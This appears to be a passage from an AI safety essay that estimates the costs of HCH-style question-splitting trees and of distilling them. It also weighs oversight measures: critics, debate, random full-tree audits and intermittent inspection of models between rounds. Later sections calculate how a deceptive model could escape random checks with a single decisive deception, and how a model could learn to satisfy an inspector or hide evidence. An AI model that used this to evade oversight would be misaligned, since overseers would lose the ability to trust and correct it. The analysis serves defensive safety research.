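Many branches don't need their full depth. For example, an economist who wants to know the width of the river can look at a map instead of consulting five colleagues. If the predicted person directly answers 30 per cent of the questions at each level between the root and the leaves, the depth-6 tree needs about 4,400 calls on average.

The predicted person can make this decision in the call that would otherwise split the question. Kang and Li instead use a separate model of 4 billion parameters to estimate the probability that the available passages already contain the answer. Their program answers directly only if this probability is at least 70 per cent. They chose a high threshold because an unnecessary split only wastes calls, while a direct answer to a question that needs several steps is usually wrong. They trained the small model on the benchmarks' answer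 keys, which would not exist for the questions people most want a deep tree to answer.

Early stopping can break the step limit. If the program mistakenly stops just below the root, one call does the work of 4,687. The notes then show someone answering a very hard question without working through it, which makes it less likely that a human wrote them. The program could allow stops only on the level just above the leaves, but the tree would still need about 17,800 calls.

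Ought's *Patchwork*, a test bed for HCH, stores answers and also uses lazy evaluation, answering a subquestion only when its answer is needed. For example, if the bridge's savings would not cover construction, nobody needs to estimate upkeep. Suppose the predicted people ask one subquestion at a time and need four out of five on average. Asking for each subquestion separately takes more calls per split, but the total still falls to about 10,900. However, the calls can no longer run in parallel, because each question depends on the answer to the one before. At ten seconds per call, the final answer takes 30 hours instead of two minutes.

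### Cheaper leaves and merged calls

Two thirds of the calls are at the leaves, where the questions are easiest. Using Qwen-3 235B instead of Fable 5.2 for the leaves of the depth-6 tree would cut their cost from $500 to about $9 and bring the whole tree down to $259. Taking three votes on every leaf would add only $19. A cheaper leaf model can't reduce the cost of the other 7,812 calls. The tree keeps its safety properties if the cheaper model is also a plain predictor, though mistakes at the leaves can affect everything above them.

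A program can also merge several calls into one. Ray found that merging a group of agents saved 35 to 87 per cent of their tokens but could make their work much worse. In one test, agents reviewed code and another model scored the result from 0 to 1. With full merging, the score was 0.313. The merged call did not use the tools that the separate agents had used to read the files, so it reviewed the code without reading it. When the system could fall back on less merging, the score rose to 0.724 and the token count fell by 10 per cent.

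Plain predictors have no tools to lose, but they might share the other fault Ray describes, where models shorten each agent's part of a merged answer. Claude Haiku, a small model, scored below the required 0.75 on every group of merged agents, so it achieved none of its potential saving of 53 to 75 per cent. Adding more background to a merged call made one group's work worse, but setting a length for each agent's part raised Haiku's score on research tasks from 0.500 to 0.709. Ray tested groups of at most four agents, so the effect of larger merges is unknown.

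If one call answers all five leaves under the same question, the depth-6 tree needs 10,937 calls, but the cost falls only to about $600 because the model still has to write all five answers. If that call also did the split and the combination, the tree would lose its lowest level. In either case, one predicted person does the work of several and sees all the questions at once. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment suggests this makes answers easier to sway, so merging weakens the readable record as well as the step limit.

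### Distilling only the bottom of the tree

Partial distillation saves far more. The laboratory trains a model to answer as a shallow tree would, and uses it in place of the lower levels. The original predictor still splits the questions above those levels and combines the answers. If the original predictor handles the top two levels, it has 6 questions to split and combine, which takes 12 calls. The distilled model answers the 25 questions below them in one call each, so the whole answer takes 37 calls.

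The table assumes 10,000 labels per round, as before, and ten minutes of a person's time for each call that distillation replaces. The break-even figures exclude the compute needed to update the weights.

| Levels distilled | Calls per answer | Work replaced by each distilled call | Calls to make the labels | Break-even queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,687 | 70 minutes | 70,000 | 4 |
| 2 | 937 | 6 hours | 140,000 | 6 |
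| 3 | 187 | 31 hours | 210,000 | 9 |
| 4 | 37 | 4 weeks | 280,000 | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 years | 420,000 | 18 |

Distilling two levels seems to be the best trade-off. It saves 96 per cent of the compute. The step limit becomes looser, but a competent economist could still redo any of the distilled answers in a day. The distilled model also needs only modest new abilities, so there is less reason to worry that training has turned it into a planner with aims of its own.

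Partial distillation does little to improve the worst-case error limit, because distilling two levels still replaces 3,750 of the tree's 3,906 internal nodes. But it does make errors easier to find. The record still contains 781 questions and answers, so a reviewer can trace a bad verdict to one of the 625 distilled answers and redo that answer.

Those 625 answers now all come from the same trained model instead of a predictor of human text. If that model has learned to defer to clients, the answers may all err in the same direction. When the original predictor combines them, it will not correct a figure that is consistently too low.

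### Staying close to the original predictor

When distillation takes several rounds, the laboratory can start each round from the original predictor instead of the previous round's model. Unwanted changes then cannot build up in the weights, although they can still pass through the labels. Redwood Research considers the original base model a good starting point because today's base models are unlikely to have coherent aims. Distillation also takes little enough compute that the laboratory can repeat it with a different selection of data if the first attempt goes wrong.

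A model that starts fresh each round has to relearn the lower levels. If every round trains on all the labels so far, six rounds use 210,000 training examples instead of 60,000. If we count the compute used to update the weights, this raises the break-even point for full distillation from 26 queries to 45. For two levels the extra compute is trivial, because the number of examples rises only from 20,000 to 30,000.

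Hubinger and colleagues suggest mixing pre-training data into fine-tuning, or penalising divergence from the original predictor, so that the model must stay able to predict text in general. If pre-training data made up half of the training text, the break-even point would rise from 26 queries to 33. The mixture encourages the model to keep the machinery for predicting text such as poems and tax forms, but does not ensure that the model uses this machinery when it answers a question about a bridge.

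A heading on each label could help with that. Redwood Research proposes training a model on text under headings that distinguish a potentially misaligned AI from an aligned one, then using the aligned heading in later training. For a tree, a laboratory could give each label a heading that truthfully identifies it as the output of a question-splitting program, and mix these labels with human text under human headings. The model might then learn about the program without changing how it predicts people, though the distilled calls would explicitly predict a program instead of a human.

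A penalty on divergence, whose theory came up earlier, cannot by itself keep dangerous outputs rare. Suppose that the original predictor produces some kind of output with probability p, and the trained model produces it with probability q. The KL divergence of the trained model from the original is then at least

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Teaching the model to give a verdict 90 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent requires a divergence of at least 1.76. A penalty that allows this much divergence would also allow a dangerous output to rise from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 20 per cent. Ordinary training has no particular reason to cause that rise, but a penalty strict enough to rule it out would also prevent the model from learning the tree's answers.

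### Training a soft prompt

A soft prompt is a series of vectors that the program puts before the user's text, where the model would normally receive its internal representation of words. Training adjusts only these vectors, so it changes the context and keeps the fixed-weights property. Removing the vectors restores the original predictor exactly.

*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) used this method to distil a system of two models. One model answers the user, and a second, the guard, replaces any answer it classifies as unsafe with a refusal. For Llama3-1B, the guard raised the share of safe responses to a set of harmful requests from 71 to 99 per cent. It also raised the compute per token from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations and doubled the memory needed, which is a lot for a phone.

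The researchers trained 100 vectors to make the answering model give its usual answer when the guard would approve it and refuse otherwise. On Gemma2-2B and Llama3-3B, this improved the safety score by about 20 per cent, using less than 10 per cent more compute and less than 1 per cent more memory. The training questions did not include adversarial requests like those in the test. On a separate set of attempts to trick the models into unsafe answers, the score rose by only a little more than 5 per cent.

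Soft prompts also scored higher on safety than LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights, when both had the same number of trainable values. The gap exceeded 20 per cent in some comparisons. However, soft prompts made the model less useful. In the version that the researchers mainly studied, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 52.5 to 48.5 per cent, and a score for following instructions fell from 68.9 to 65.4. The safety scores may also be somewhat too high, because the model that judged the results belongs to the same family as the guard used to train the prompt.

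Alfarra and colleagues prove a guarantee based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two systems give to the same event. On a test with scores between −1 and 1, the two systems' average scores differ by at most twice this distance. This guarantee is useful for common behaviour but not for rare dangers, because even a distance of 0.01, which would be an excellent imitation, allows up to one extra dangerous answer in every hundred.

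A tree is also harder to distil than a guard. The answering model can already refuse, so a guard's soft prompt only has to teach it when to. A deep tree's answers require an ability that the predictor lacks in a single call, and 100 vectors seem unlikely to supply it. They might be enough to distil the lowest level, which would leave 4,687 calls, but nobody has tested this. Training a soft prompt is closer to conditioning than other training is, because the vectors take the place of a context. But nobody can read the vectors to see what kind of author they describe, as they could with a context made of words.

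### Keeping the tree as a check

A laboratory that distils the whole tree can still use parts of the tree to check the distilled model's answers. In a one-level check, the original predictor splits the question, the distilled model answers the parts, and the predictor combines them. This takes b + 2 calls, or seven. The program then compares the combined answer with the distilled model's direct answer, and can run the full tree if the two disagree. If they disagree on 2 per cent of questions, the average answer takes about 477 calls and costs $15.

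Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the subanswers come from the model under test. If the model has never learned about ice damage, it will probably leave the damage out of both answers. A deeper check can pick one of the five subanswers, test it in the same way, and continue down to the leaves, which the original predictor answers. Each such path takes 42 calls. If only one leaf is bad, a random path finds it with probability b^−d, or 1 in 15,625. A 95 per cent chance of finding it would take about 47,000 paths, which together use 84 times as many calls as running the whole tree.

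A critic who can point to the fault makes the search much shorter. If the verdict is wrong, the critic says whether a subanswer is wrong, the subquestions were badly chosen, or the verdict doesn't follow from the subanswers. If it is a subanswer, the program moves down to it and the critic chooses again, so that after at most six levels the dispute is about a single step that a person can judge. Debate, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* lists among the major proposals, works the same way. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge has to settle only their final point of disagreement.

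If the critic picks the right branch with probability a at each level, it reaches the bad leaf with probability a⁶. Choosing at random among five branches gives a = 0.2. A critic that is right half the time at each level finds the leaf in 1 case in 64, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time finds it in 53 per cent of cases. Following up a false accusation takes only 42 calls.

A good critic is hard to find. A second copy of the distilled model may overlook frozen rivers too. Training a critic by rewarding it for winning arguments gives it an incentive to sway the judge, which is a problem the tree was meant to avoid. The original predictor could instead predict how a sceptical engineer would respond to the council's report. The criticism would then still be a prediction of what a human would say, but nobody knows how often the engineer would point to the right branch.

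A deceptive model can still take the gamble that Hubinger and colleagues warn of unless the program checks every answer before anyone acts on it. If the full tree checks 1 per cent of answers at random, which adds about 234 calls per answer on average, a model that deceives once has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection, and one that deceives 100 times has a 37 per cent chance. Random checks therefore discourage repeated small deceptions but do little about a single decisive one. When a decision could do great harm, running the tree first costs $750, which is little compared with the harm it could prevent.

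### Inspecting the model between rounds

*An overview of 11 proposals* describes a safeguard called intermittent oversight, in which a human inspects each new version of the model with help from an earlier one. The inspector checks the model itself instead of its answers, searching for inputs that make it misbehave and using transparency tools to examine its internal workings. Six rounds of distillation would require six inspections. If each took 100,000 calls, the break-even point for full distillation would rise from 26 queries to 51, so the compute needed for inspection is not the main obstacle.

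The timing of the inspections matters more, because they have to catch deception as soon as it begins. A model that is already deceptive may hide the evidence. The proposal therefore suggests looking for a condition that rules out deception and is easier to verify. One candidate is myopia, which here means that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the output's consequences. Myopia goes further than having no stake in consequences, because it describes how the model actually chooses and not only how it was trained.

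Nobody can yet verify this reliably in a large model, and models might never pass the inspections if they are too opaque. A variant of the proposal trains the model to lower the probability of catastrophe that the inspector assigns to it. This could remove faults that an occasional inspection would only report, but it could also teach the model to satisfy the inspector without becoming safer. If the inspections are kept out of the training objective, they at least remain independent evidence.

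These methods can be combined. With two levels distilled, storing answers at Kang and Li's rate on every level would reduce the number of calls from 937 to about 370, or $12 per answer. The table gives the options for the depth-6 tree at the Fable 5.2 price, excluding the cost of training. It assumes that 23.1 per cent of questions have stored answers, that 30 per cent of branches stop early at each level, and that any training is plain imitation. Rewarding the model for the effects of its answers would give it a stake in consequences.

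| Option | Calls per answer | Cost | Human source | No stake in consequences | Step limit | Readable record | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 23,437 | $750 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Cheaper predictor at the leaves | 23,437 | $259 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Merged leaves | 10,937 | $600 | Kept | Kept | Weakened | Weakened | Kept |
| Stored answers | 5,500 | $176 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
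| Early stopping | 4,400 | $141 | Kept if stops are sound | Kept | Kept if stops are sound | Shorter | Kept |
| Soft prompt for the lowest level (untested) | 4,687 | $150 | Uncertain at the bottom | Mostly kept | About an hour's work | Top five levels | Kept |
| Two levels distilled | 937 | $30 | Top four levels | Mostly kept | A day's work | Top four levels | Lost in training |
| Four levels distilled | 37 | $1.18 | Top two levels | Mostly kept | Four weeks' work | Top two levels | Lost in training |
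| Full distillation with a one-level check | 8 | $0.26 | Only in the check | Mostly kept | Lost | Only in the check | Lost in training |
| Full distillation | 1 | $0.03 | Lost | Mostly kept | Lost | Lost | Lost in training |
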